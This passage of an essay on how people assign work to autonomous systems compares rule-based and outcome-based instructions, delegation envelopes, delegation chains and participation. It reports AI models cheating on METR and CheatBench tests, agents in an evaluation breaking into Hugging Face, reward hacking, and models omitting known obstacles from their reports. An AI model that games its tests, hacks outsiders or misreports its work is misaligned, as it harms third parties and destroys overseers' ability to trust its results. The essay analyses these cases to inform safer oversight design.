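| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | about 71 hours | 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The choice of method also changes how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven full-time working weeks.

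An automatic test of this kind is close to a mandate, since it checks the result and leaves most of the method open. A model that steals the answer can submit the same file as one that solves the task, so METR had to look at what the model did to tell them apart. A mandate is supposed to make that unnecessary. The figure of 11.3 hours depends on METR having caught the cheating. The result doesn't show how often the model would cheat in ordinary work, and METR thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks may have affected the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

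Later tests suggest that the problem varies widely between models. The Center for AI Safety built a benchmark, CheatBench, to count such shortcuts. IT Brew reports that the probability of cheating on it was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Google's Gemini and 78% for xAI's Grok. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports separate tests by the security company Gray Swan, with rates of 4.1% for Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

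GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Yet thezvi describes the same model as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not that matches the user's intent. Both could be right, since a model can avoid the shortcuts in 25 scenarios and still write to please a grader. The cheating rate is also a measured outcome, so a low rate doesn't show what a model will do elsewhere.

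Defenders of mandating can reply that the assigner should use a better measure. This works well when the outcome is physical and easy to repeat. Training time in the speedrun is hard to fake, and when METR carefully checked the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, they turned out to be random noise. The server operator could likewise have counted the pages visitors received, and would have seen the number fall from 1,000 to 900. But someone has to notice a gap between the measure and the intended outcome before closing it, and the assignee may find the next gap first.

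### Why stronger rewards can make the work worse

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, explains why a reward can damage work even when nobody cheats. It concerns jobs with several parts, some easier to measure than others. One example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but miss the curiosity and creative thinking that teachers also encourage. If preparing for the tests takes time from everything else, a bigger bonus for scores means that teachers give up more pay when they spend time on what the tests miss.

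A small version of the model shows the effect. A worker puts effort a into a task the employer can measure and effort b into one the employer can't. The employer pays k for each unit of a. The worker also gets some satisfaction from the work itself, tires as the effort grows, and finds each task harder the more effort the other takes. Suppose the worker chooses a and b to maximise

ka + 6(a + b) − ½a² − ½b² − ½ab

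Solving this gives a = 4 + 4k/3 and b = 4 − 2k/3. Suppose the work is worth a × b to the employer before pay, so that neither part has any value without the other.

| Reward k | Measured effort a | Unmeasured effort b | Total effort | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

A small reward helps because the worker does more in total. At a reward of 3 that gain is gone. At 6 the worker works 50% harder than with no reward but produces nothing of value, although an employer who looked only at the measured task would see work on it triple.

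Holmström and Milgrom derive the best reward for the measured task when the other task can't be measured at all:

k = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring work on one task makes the other. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of luck in the measurement. The formula balances the value of the work against the worker's effort and risk. In the example, where there is no risk, it gives a reward of about 0.86. If the unmeasured task is valuable enough, the best reward is zero or even negative. This is the paper's explanation for why many employers pay a fixed wage even though they could measure part of the job.

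Software doesn't get tired, so C₁₂ has to stand for something else that both tasks need, such as money, time or computing power. The server manager has one budget of 240 euros, so money it spends on fast pages can't go to something the mandate doesn't measure. If the tasks share nothing scarce, C₁₂ is zero and rewarding one doesn't harm the other.

Reward also works differently for a program, which receives no salary. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely. IT Brew explains that much of the recent progress in AI reasoning came from rewarding results that a computer can check, but that this can also teach models to look for hidden answer keys and other loopholes. The economic model can treat a loophole as another activity that raises the measurement without adding value, so more pressure on the score also makes the loophole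 more attractive.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work into two jobs, one with strong rewards for easily measured tasks and another for tasks that are hard to measure. For the web servers, one program could handle speed and another could handle backups. The operator would also have to split the budget, or the speed program could still spend the money needed for backups.

### Harm to things the mandate doesn't mention

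An outcome specifies only a few features of the world. The set G contains every day with fast pages and a small enough bill, including days when something else went badly wrong. An assignee that compares methods only by speed and cost has no reason to prefer harmless ones, and a harmful method will sometimes be cheaper.

For example, the server manager could stop making nightly backups, which use the same database as the visitors do. Pages would load faster and the day would belong to G, but if a disk failed months later, nobody could restore the customers' orders. The program could also speed up pages by storing copies of them, but if it stores a page built for a logged-in customer, it may show that customer's address to the next visitor. Both methods produce the fast pages that the operator wanted, and the monitor measures their speed correctly.

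The harm can also fall on outsiders. IT Brew describes a series of security incidents in which AI agents hacked or otherwise misbehaved to achieve the goals they were given in an evaluation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

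People rarely need to spell out such conditions to each other. An officer with orders to reach a bridge by noon already knows the laws of war and the customs of the army. An assigner can write the missing conditions down as limits for an autonomous system, but has to think of them first.

A system's success on standard tests is weak evidence that it will respect conditions nobody wrote down. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its earlier tasks differ from real work. None of the tasks involved other autonomous agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few punished mistakes. A system can do well on tasks like these without having to avoid damaging anything else.

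### When the result comes too late to judge

Judging a task by its result works only if the result arrives in time to act on it. The server operator can see the figures each night and change the mandate the next morning, so a mistake lasts only a day. Suppose the operator had instead asked the program to keep as many customers as possible over the coming year. A change the program makes to the site in January might drive customers off in the autumn, when their subscriptions end. Until then, the operator doesn't know the result but still has to decide whether to let the program continue. Rules avoid this problem because an auditor can check each action against them as it happens.

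The usual remedy is to track something that changes sooner, such as complaints or visits. But the program is then judged by that early signal, and may be able to improve it without keeping any more customers, for instance by making the complaint form harder to find.

Some work is hard to judge even after it is finished. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that goals can change during a project and that people may disagree at the end about whether the work was done well. Most AI benchmarks avoid this problem by using self-contained tasks that are easy to verify. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this selection makes models look more capable than they are in real work.

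OpenAI's figures give his argument some support. In June, METR's most cautious estimate was that GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed on 50% of 11.3-hour tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. The tasks and the ways of judging success differed, so the gap doesn't measure the exaggeration exactly.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's newer tests, including some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations in these tests, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The article also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

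According to the article, a likely reason is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If so, current models will tend to be weakest at producing the outcomes that an assigner is least able to check.

While the assigner waits, the assignee's own account is often the main evidence of progress. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the two models, which found that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

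## The case for combining outcomes, limits and reasons

An assigner can set both rules and an outcome. The operator of the web servers could keep the mandate to serve pages quickly within a daily budget and add two limits: never skip a backup, and never show one customer's stored page to another. The operator could also explain that the purpose is to let customers find products and pay for them. That would give a program a reason to keep the payment page fast, which the 95% target alone does not.

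In the notation used earlier for the two pure forms, a combined assignment permits only the policies that pass every test:

Π(ρ, G, F) = Π(ρ) ∩ Π(G) ∩ Π(F)

Here ρ stands for the decision rules, G for the acceptable outcomes, and Π(F) for the policies that never break a limit in the set F. Adding a test can never enlarge the permitted set, and it may leave the set empty. Finding that the set is empty can be useful. When the database slowed down, a program given the outcome as well as the rules could have detected that it could not satisfy both and alerted the operator before removing a server.

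On this view, delegating and mandating are the ends of a range, and a good assigner picks a point on it for each task. In an example from *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), a traveller can tell an assistant only to get them to Los Angeles on Monday, or can also specify the booking site, a non-stop flight if possible, a car and a hotel. In slides on automation, NASA (2015) argued against fixing the level in advance, because the best level depends on the mission, the operator's condition and circumstances such as rain or darkness.

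### Calling a play

*Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) argues that a supervisor can move along this range only if the person and the machine share a model of the work, arranged as a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks. The paper's design, Playbook, is named after the set of plays a sports team learns. A coach can call a play in a few words because the players already know what it involves, and can add instructions when the usual version isn't suitable.

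Miller defines "Overfly target", a play for uncrewed aircraft, as getting an aircraft with a suitable sensor close enough to a target and taking images. Its subtasks include getting an aircraft airborne, flying to the target and photographing it. Flying to the target is further divided into flights between waypoints. The operator can give commands at any of these levels.

| Level of detail | The operator's commands | What the planning software decides |
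|---|---|---|
| Whole play | Overfly this target | Which aircraft to use, how to get it airborne, the route and the photography |
| Subtasks | Get airborne, then fly to the target | The aircraft and the route |
| Single steps | Fly to this waypoint, then to the next one | How to fly each leg |

An operator may need to specify very little. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for combat aircraft with a play called "Airfield Denial". The software's task model already includes the approach, attack and return, and sometimes an attack on air defences. The operator must supply a target, home base, staging point and rendezvous point. As few as five selections can produce a plan for several aircraft. The operator can also specify more, down to the altitude at take-off, and hand the unfinished plan to the software at any point. The software reports when a plan can't work, for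 instance because the target is too far away for the available fuel.

Calling a play isn't quite mandating, however, because a play is still a kind of action. The prototype accepted plans and things the plan had to include, but not goals. Its aircraft could therefore complete every part of an airfield-denial mission and still leave the airfield usable. Miller thought adding goals would take only a slight change to the task model.

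Sometimes an assigner has neither a single goal nor a plan. For these cases Miller proposes a "policy", which here means a set of values for different results, not the function π above. In a prototype for sharing battlefield bandwidth, requests for weather information might get an importance of 0.2, while a reconnaissance team's request for weather data from a particular satellite gets 0.8. Higher commanders can have policies too. In one example, an officer's policy gives a request 0.9, but a superior's rating of 0.5 replaces it. The next commander up rates the request at 0.7 and averages that with the 0.5 to get 0.6. The system can use these numbers to decide what to prefer in situations nobody foresaw, but they don't include the reasons for the preference.

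Miller separates the detail of an instruction from the authority to act on it, a distinction that a single range leaves out. With full authority, the assignee doesn't have to report. With less, it may have to inform the supervisor, allow the supervisor to override it, or wait for approval. With still less, it can only recommend a plan or comment on the supervisor's. Authority can vary within one play, so the software might need approval for how it gets an aircraft airborne but have full authority over the route. It can also vary by resource, as when a company lets software use the company's drone freely but makes it ask before using the battalion's. An assigner who states only an outcome can therefore keep close control by requiring approval of the plan, and one who specifies every waypoint can let the aircraft fly them unsupervised.

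*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) provides the main evidence for Playbook. It reports three experiments with a simulated game of capture the flag, in which each participant supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. In the first, the Playbook interface raised the success rate and shortened the missions when opponents switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, participants did best when they could use both plays and manual waypoints, although they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the commands could be and whether a play could apply to several robots at once. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but not with eight.

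The second experiment is good evidence for the range view because it tested a mixture against its parts. But the advantage disappeared with eight robots, and supervisors want help most when they have many machines to watch. Choosing the right level for each machine also takes attention, which may explain the result, though the result alone doesn't establish the cause.

### Acting, asking and stopping

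Playbook lets a supervisor decide how much to specify, but a system at work also has to decide whether a particular action is within its authority. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, address this with a delegation envelope, a set of actions that the assigner authorises in advance. An action belongs to the envelope D only if it passes four tests:

D = {a in A : task(a) and evidence(a) and method(a) and authority(a)}

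The task test checks whether the action does what the assigner requested. The evidence test covers the information behind the action, the method test covers the procedure, and the authority test checks whether the system may take the action in its role. The system acts alone inside the envelope and asks a question at the boundary. Outside the envelope, it must either abstain or escalate the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

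Armesto and Kolb's main example is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." The task test requires the new flight to get the right traveller there before the meeting starts. The evidence test requires the current travel policy and seat data less than 15 minutes old. The method test requires the agent to check the policy before searching, and to release any held seat if nobody approves the booking. The agent has authority over domestic trips in the same cabin if the extra fare is at most 200. The two fares in the table below are illustrative.

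| Action | The four tests | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a seat on a domestic flight that costs 120 more | Passes all of them | Holds the seat and drafts a message |
| Hold a seat on a domestic flight that costs 195 more | Passes, but the fare is close to the cap | Asks first |
| Change an international flight | Fails the authority test | Escalates or does nothing |

The cheaper domestic flight would also fail if the seat data were an hour old, even if the fare turned out to be correct. This is one advantage of checking limits and reasons as well as the result.

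The middle row shows a gap in the definition. The formula puts every action either in D or outside it, with no separate category for actions near the limit. Armesto and Kolb's sample code lets the agent act alone up to 200, which would include the fare of 195, but their discussion has the agent ask about an increase near the cap. An assigner who wants the agent to ask in such cases has to say where "near" begins, for instance at 180.

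The tests are also often uncertain, since a program may have to infer from an ordinary sentence what its user wants. Armesto and Kolb therefore give a second version, in which the required confidence depends on how severe the action is:

D_α = {a in A : P(a passes all four tests) ≥ α(R(a))}

R(a) is the severity of the action, and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. Suppose an agent is 98% sure that an action passes each of four independent tests. The probability that it passes all four is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. That would meet a 90% threshold for holding a seat but not a 99% threshold for buying a ticket. To reach 99%, the agent would have to be about 99.75% sure of each test.

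Armesto and Kolb don't give a formula for α, but comparing costs suggests one. Let p be the probability that an action passes, h the cost of taking it when it doesn't, and c the cost of asking a question that always gets the right answer. Acting without asking has an expected cost of (1 − p)h, so it is no more expensive than asking when

p ≥ 1 − c/h

If a question takes up two euros' worth of somebody's time, the threshold is 90% for an error costing 20 euros and 99.9% for an error costing 2,000 euros. A higher c lowers the threshold, so a busy supervisor should want the system to ask less often about the same action.

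Testing actions one at a time can still miss a harmful combination. For example, a company might let an employee draft and approve payments, but forbid anyone to approve a payment they drafted. Armesto and Kolb add a test of the whole sequence of actions, which covers such conflicts and the total risk. Their framework is conceptual, and they report no experiment with it. Both are executives of the company that develops two of their example systems.

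### Passing the task on

An assignee often gives part of its task to another system, which may never see the original instruction. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for such chains of delegation.

Tomašev and colleagues say authority should narrow at each step. If the server manager asks a second program to prepare stored copies of product pages, it should pass on permission to read those pages and nothing else. The second program then can't store a customer's account page, however it interprets its task. For risky work, they want permissions to last only as long as the task and sometimes to require a person's approval. They also want a way to cancel permissions along the whole chain if one system starts behaving suspiciously.

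Narrowing works well for access but needs care with budgets. If the server manager has 240 euros and allows two helpers to spend 240 each, neither helper's limit exceeds the manager's, but together they can spend 480, so somebody has to keep a running total of all spending.

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish monitoring the final result from monitoring the process, including its intermediate states, resource use and methods. Monitoring the process takes more resources, but they consider it essential for work that is long, critical or sensitive to method. It partly addresses the problem of outcomes that arrive too late. They also recommend dividing a task until somebody can verify each piece. That should help with software, where tests can check separate components, but it is less promising for choosing a research direction, because each experiment may be easy to check without anyone knowing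 whether it was the right one to run.

Suppose program A assigns a task to B, and B assigns part of it to C. A may have no agreement with C and no way to observe C's work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B monitor C and send A a signed report. A then has to judge how well B monitors others, perhaps with the help of an independent certifier. The signature proves that B signed the report and that nobody has altered it since, but the report can still be wrong.

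The original purpose is also more likely to get lost in a longer chain. Each assignee may accept any instruction that doesn't break an obvious rule, so a small misunderstanding by B can become C's task. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question a request that is technically safe but ambiguous in context. C can do this much better if B passes on the reason along with the task. So although permissions should narrow along the chain, the purpose and any limits that apply to C's part should reach C intact.

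### What designers write down

Designers often leave these decisions scattered through prompts, software settings and descriptions of the tools an agent can use. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes collecting them in two documents before anyone builds the system.

Designers use one document, the Agency Justification Record, to assess whether a job needs an autonomous agent. Good candidates are jobs with steps that nobody can list in advance, messy information and actions across several systems. Designers must also be able to check progress, contain the harm from mistakes, and state how much the agent must improve on the existing method. For an agent that coordinates hospital discharges, Arora and colleagues suggest a target of reducing delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. In their other example, reviewing computer code, they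 reject an agent because the steps are mostly predictable and a simpler use of a language model would do.

If the agent passes, designers write an Agentic Delegation Policy with six parts.

| Part | What the designers specify | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The goal, the signs of success and when to stop | Stop if chart data are still missing after two hours |
| Authority | What the agent may do alone, may only propose, or may never do | Read charts alone, draft instructions for a clinician, never sign discharge orders |
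| Information and memory | Which sources to trust and what to keep | Delete the patient's context when the episode closes |
| Coordination | When to ask, hand over or escalate | Take unresolved conflicts between sub-agents to a clinician |
| Assurance | Monitoring, records and attacks to rehearse | Log every access to data and test the agent on notes written to manipulate it |
| Evolution | What to check when the model or its tools change | Repeat the tests of authority and escalation, and get clinical sign-off |

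It is easy to forget to tell a system when to stop. A person who has failed at something four times will usually give up or ask for help, but a program may continue until it has spent its whole budget. Arora and colleagues point out that "keep trying" is itself a decision about what the system should do.

The hospital policy treats forbidden actions more strictly than Armesto and Kolb's delegation envelope does. Approval can permit an action outside the envelope, such as changing an international flight, whereas no instruction can permit the hospital's agent to sign a discharge order. The rule protects against a hurried or deceived supervisor, but someone has to revise the policy if the prohibition turns out to be a mistake.

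Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners while designing the documents but haven't yet validated them on real systems. They give some evidence that a written policy would fill a gap. In a survey of 30 deployed agents, 25 had no published internal safety evaluation and 23 had no third-party testing. They note that developers may have run tests without disclosing them.

### An order without its reason

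A policy like this can specify what the agent should do without explaining why. Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that an assignee who doesn't know the reason for an order can't tell which departures from it would serve its purpose and which would defeat it. Suppose someone tells the travel agent to move a flight to Thursday, and an hour later the vendor cancels the meeting. An agent that knew only the order would still hold a seat, but one that also knew the trip was for the meeting could ask whether the traveller still needed to go.

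Lumbroso describes three tasks he gave to AI systems. Shortly before a lecture, he explained that he needed to see the remaining structure of his slides and his place in it, but he didn't propose a design. Three minutes later, the slides had a strip of clickable cells that marked his position. In the second case, AI systems built a mobile app while he judged it by its purpose. When he told them that some text was too small, he also explained that people had to take in the screen in one second, a reason they could apply to later screens. In the third, a model set up a software project in a few hours and recorded six open questions for him to answer.

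Lumbroso acknowledges that these are self-reported illustrations without controls. He did not repeat the tasks with bare orders for comparison, and he accepts that a skilled user with a capable model might have done as well either way. In the lecture case, the AI system also had his earlier notes on how such displays should work. The episodes show that giving reasons can be practical, but not that the reasons produced the results.

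Lumbroso also cites research on people, which found across 23 experiments that giving a reason with a request improved engagement and performance by a small to moderate amount, and slightly lowered people's sense of their own competence. These experiments are better evidence than the three episodes, though the effect may come from motivation, which a program may not have. Lumbroso offers them only as a parallel. His main argument doesn't depend on motivation, because it concerns what the assignee can work out from its information.

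The system also needs to report its reasons to the assigner. Lumbroso wants the record of every consequential choice to include a condition that would have changed the choice. In his example, a developer chooses one login method for a phone app but would choose another if security reviewers required the ability to cut off access immediately. A reviewer can test the stated condition by adding it to the original task, giving the task to the same model and seeing whether its choice changes. Lumbroso hasn't yet run this test. When he checked ten entries from real use, all ten gave the consequences of being wrong instead of such a condition.

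Giving the reason carries a risk, because an assignee can use it to justify actions beyond its remit. Officers under mission command knew their superiors' intent and still sometimes exceeded theirs. The server manager might conclude that skipping one backup would help customers on a busy day, and for that day it could be right. The limit on backups rules this out even if no one can refute its reasoning. This seems the best argument for giving both, because the reason helps the assignee within its limits and the limits still hold when it reasons badly.

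### Gaps in the limits

One objection is that limits are rules too, so they have gaps. The server manager could speed up the database by deleting old order records. It would still make backups and wouldn't show anyone another customer's page, but a customer who wanted a refund might have trouble proving a purchase.

A defender can reply that limits need less foresight than decision rules. The operator only has to know that losing customers' records is unacceptable, not what to do when the database slows down. If the operator lists forbidden actions and allows the rest, though, the program may delete the records because nobody thought to forbid it. It is much safer to list permitted actions and have the program ask before doing anything else, as the delegation envelope in effect does. But this gives up some of the inventiveness that made mandating attractive. For example, the program would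 have to ask before using stored copies of pages if the operator hadn't thought of them.

Even with a complete list, someone must judge whether an action is on it, and that is often the assignee. Suppose a program is 99% sure that each of 100 actions is authorised, but only 90 are. If it acts without asking whenever it is at least 95% sure, it takes all 100 actions, including the ten unauthorised ones. The formula works as designed, but the program's probabilities are wrong. This is a realistic worry because Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are mistaken.

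The best reply is to enforce some limits outside the assignee, so that they hold however confident the program is. A payment system can refuse any charge above 240 euros, and the operator can keep the backups in an account that the server manager can't open. Miller's military example is a standing rule that a person must approve every weapons release, so the software never has to judge whether a particular release is serious enough to ask about.

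This works for limits that a simple check can recognise, such as a price or a type of action, but not for judging whether an unusual step serves the customer. For such cases, Armesto and Kolb propose measuring both how often a system takes unauthorised actions without escalating and how often it escalates when it could have acted alone. Measuring only unauthorised actions would give a perfect score to a system that escalates every decision.

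### When questions cost more than they save

A system that asks about everything saves no work. Suppose a person needs 10 minutes to rebook a trip, answering a question from an automated travel agent takes 2 minutes, and writing and testing the agent's instructions takes 3 hours. The table shows how many trips the agent has to handle before it saves more time than people spend on its instructions and questions.

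| Questions per trip | Minutes saved per trip | Trips needed to come out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 19 |
| 1 | 8 | 23 |
| 4 | 2 | 91 |
| 5 | 0 | Never |

Real interruptions probably take more than the two minutes, because the person also has to remember what they were doing. Miller accepts the general point, saying that an assigner who hands over no authority saves no work and that a poorly trained or mismatched assignee can create more work than it saves.

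Frequent questions can also produce careless answers. Lumbroso observes that several coding agents ask people to approve commands whose consequences they can't assess in the time available. Explanations may not help, because in an experiment he cites, they made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The formula for α assumed that every question gets the right answer. If a tired supervisor approves everything, that assumption is false, and the questions take time without preventing the errors.

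Defenders have several ways to reduce the number of questions. An answer can become part of the standing instructions, so that the agent asks about fares near the cap once and not on every trip. If an action is easy to undo, the supervisor can let the system proceed unless someone overrides it, instead of waiting for approval. Some questions can also wait. Lumbroso answered the six open questions in his software project from his phone, when it suited him, because each came with enough context.

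These measures work best for tasks that recur. A person who rebooks one trip a year will never recover the three hours. Tomašev and colleagues recommend skipping the measures for tasks that are short, predictable and unimportant, since negotiating and checking them can take more effort than the tasks are worth. For example, an operator who wants a test server to restart at midnight can simply write the rule.

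## Relationships that neither form describes, and the case for participation

Rules, outcomes and mixtures of the two all describe a task that one party assigns to another. Some arrangements between people and autonomous systems don't fit this description, either because the person's work depends on what the system does or because nobody gave the system its task.

### When the system hands out the work

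*Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes breast-screening software, made by a company called Vara, that decides which mammograms a radiologist should examine. The software handles the cases it is confident about and refers the rest. In a study the paper cites, this arrangement reduced the radiologist's workload and was better at both finding cancers and clearing healthy patients than either the software or a radiologist alone. Other research the paper cites suggests that people make bad decisions about what to delegate because they misjudge their own abilities and the difficulty of a task, which is a reason to let software make the choice.

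A system can be an assigner, so the direction of the assignment isn't itself a problem. The difficulty is that the radiologist's task depends on decisions her instructions don't mention. Suppose 8 of 1,000 mammograms show cancer. If a radiologist reads them all, 0.8% of her cases are cancers. If the software clears 700 and refers 300, including 7 of the cancers, that share rises to 2.3% and she no longer sees the easy cases. She can't find the eighth cancer, because it never reaches her. If the company later adjusts the software to refer only 200, her job changes again without any new instructions.

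It is also doubtful that the radiologist is the software's assignee. She and the software both work for the clinic, and she owes her results to the clinic and its patients. Guggenberger and colleagues analyse such cases with principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies people who act on behalf of others. In this theory, the assigner may not know whether the assignee is capable or may not see what the assignee does. Software can have both problems, since it may have no information about how tired the radiologist is. One classical remedy is to pay the assignee for results, which the software cannot do. Guggenberger and colleagues conclude that the classical remedies aren't enough here. They also warn that people lose control of the process when a system decides who does what, which makes accountability unclear.

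### When the person only watches

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a different problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate everything they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, and even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. The operator then has to take over when the job is hardest, out of practice and knowing little about how the fault developed.

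Bainbridge's irony is that better automation can make this worse. If the program that manages the web servers hands control to an engineer once a week, and six engineers take turns, each gets about nine takeovers a year. If an improved version needs help only once a year, each engineer gets one takeover every six years, and it will probably be hard. Bainbridge concluded that the systems that need the fewest interventions may need the greatest investment in operator training.

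An employer could write the engineer's job as a rule ("take over when the program fails") or as an outcome ("keep the site running"). Neither gives the engineer the necessary recent practice and knowledge of the situation, which depend on what the program does between failures. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010) starts from this kind of interdependence and argues that it must shape a system's autonomy. The program running the web servers might therefore show the engineers what it is compensating for and leave them some routine faults to fix by hand. An employer who looked only at the program's success rate would have no reason to ask for either feature.

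### When nobody sets the common task

Suppose 100 homes on a street each have a battery and a program that charges it. The owners bought them separately, and each told their program to charge at full power when electricity is cheapest. When the price drops at midnight, every home draws 5 kW for its battery on top of its usual 1 kW, so the street draws 600 kW through a cable that can carry 300 kW. A safety switch cuts off the whole street, although every program has followed its owner's instructions.

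Mandating doesn't prevent this either. If every owner asks for a full battery by 7 a.m. at the lowest cost, every program still has a reason to start at midnight. If one program waited, the load would fall only to 595 kW. In the earlier notation out(π, e), each program's e includes the 99 other batteries, which its owner doesn't control.

The cable has 200 kW to spare after ordinary use, enough to charge 40 batteries at a time. If each battery needs two hours, groups of 40, 40 and 20 can all finish by six in the morning. But no owner can assign this schedule to the other 99, and nobody else has done so. The network company might try, though it would first need authority over batteries it doesn't own.

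### When a system starts without being asked

The last case is a system that acts on a goal its user never gave it. The goal may come from the designer, or the system may have inferred it from the user's behaviour. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) gives a theory of such proactive systems. He argues that most current agents can work out what to do once they have a task. Before that comes the question of whether to act, ask, wait or deliberately do nothing at a given moment, which he calls the activation problem.

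In Ferreira's example, a personal assistant notices three things at about the same time. A computer system at its user's workplace is in serious trouble, relatives are writing about something at the children's school, and the user has been sitting still for hours. The assistant should probably report the trouble at work immediately, suggest a walk at the next pause and summarise the messages later. But if a message said that a child was on the way to hospital, the assistant should report that first. A fixed order of priority would therefore fail, and the instruction "tell me what matters" would leave the assistant to work out almost everything.

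Whether the assistant may act at all is a separate matter. Ferreira calls an agent delegated only if somebody holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorization for the agent to act on that person's behalf. He uses "mandate" in its everyday sense, not to mean an instruction that states an outcome. He calls an agent without this authorization autonomous, even if its goals originally came from somebody else. An autonomous agent still has an owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down.

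Suppose a user has authorized an assistant to manage her calendar, and its designer has also given it the goal of looking after users' health. The assistant detects that she has been sitting still all day and books a doctor's appointment. The appointment may be a good idea, and the assistant has authority over her calendar, but she gave it neither a rule nor an outcome concerning her health. Ferreira holds that a capable system loses agency when it goes outside what somebody authorized, even if its action is correct in itself. For an assistant that is always present, he proposes a standing authorization that has limits and that the user can withdraw. With that authorization, the assistant has something like a very open mandate. Without it, the language of assignment doesn't apply, because nobody assigned anything. Ferreira presents a theory and reports no experiments.

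### Participation

Brazier and van der Veer proposed participation in 2009, in *Interactive distributed and networked autonomous systems: delegation or participation*. Caroline Nevejan, who studies how technology affects presence and trust, then developed the idea with Brazier in a series of papers. *Sense of Participation*, by Bohorquez, Nevejan and Brazier, uses "participatory systems" to mean networks of people, technology and the natural environment in which people take part and accept responsibility for what they say and do. Its examples are Facebook, Twitter, the TomTom navigation service and financial markets.

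The mechanism is local coordination. Nevejan and Brazier's *Participatory Distributed Systems design* describes every participant as acting in its own interest, for its own well-being and survival. If the participants do this according to certain rules, their combined results carry out the system's "mission". On the street with the batteries, the owners might agree that the local price rises as more batteries charge. Some programs would then wait until three in the morning because charging would be cheaper, and none would need to be given the task of protecting the cable.

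Participation requires more than connection. Nevejan and Brazier (2011), in *Time Design for Building Trust in Communities of Systems and People*, say that participants must be able to negotiate and to accept responsibility and liability. They must also be able to recognise one another as they move through time and place. Nevejan's earlier position paper, *Spacio-temporal movements in communities of practice* (2009), adds that a participant contributes to the community and helps to judge what caused what, but doesn't rule it. Events in the community can also change the participant. By this standard, a navigation program that never changed a route after a driver objected would be a poor participant, even if its routes were good.

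People also decide when to join in and when to leave. Nevejan and Brazier think designers should plan for this, including how an engagement starts and ends and what happens in a crisis. They conclude that everyone involved needs to know the status of the engagement at all times. This bears directly on Bainbridge's problem. An engineer who spends ten minutes each morning reviewing the server manager's decisions with it, and who can see at a glance whether the program is having trouble, has a better chance of taking over than one who deals with it only when an alarm goes off.

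In this account, trust comes from sustained engagement. Nevejan and Brazier connect it with a track record of sharing information, keeping promises, making intentions clear and building a reputation. More contact doesn't always increase trust. In their example, employers in India's outsourcing industry monitored everything workers did around the clock, which led to low trust.

Trust also depends on what Nevejan calls witnessed presence. Nevejan and Brazier define witnessing as perceiving something and being able to act on it. A witness can step in or tell others afterwards, and accepts some responsibility for what happens next. A neighbour who sees that the street's cable is close to its limit is a witness in this sense if she can switch off her own charger, but a spectator if she can do nothing about it.

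### Time, place, action and relation

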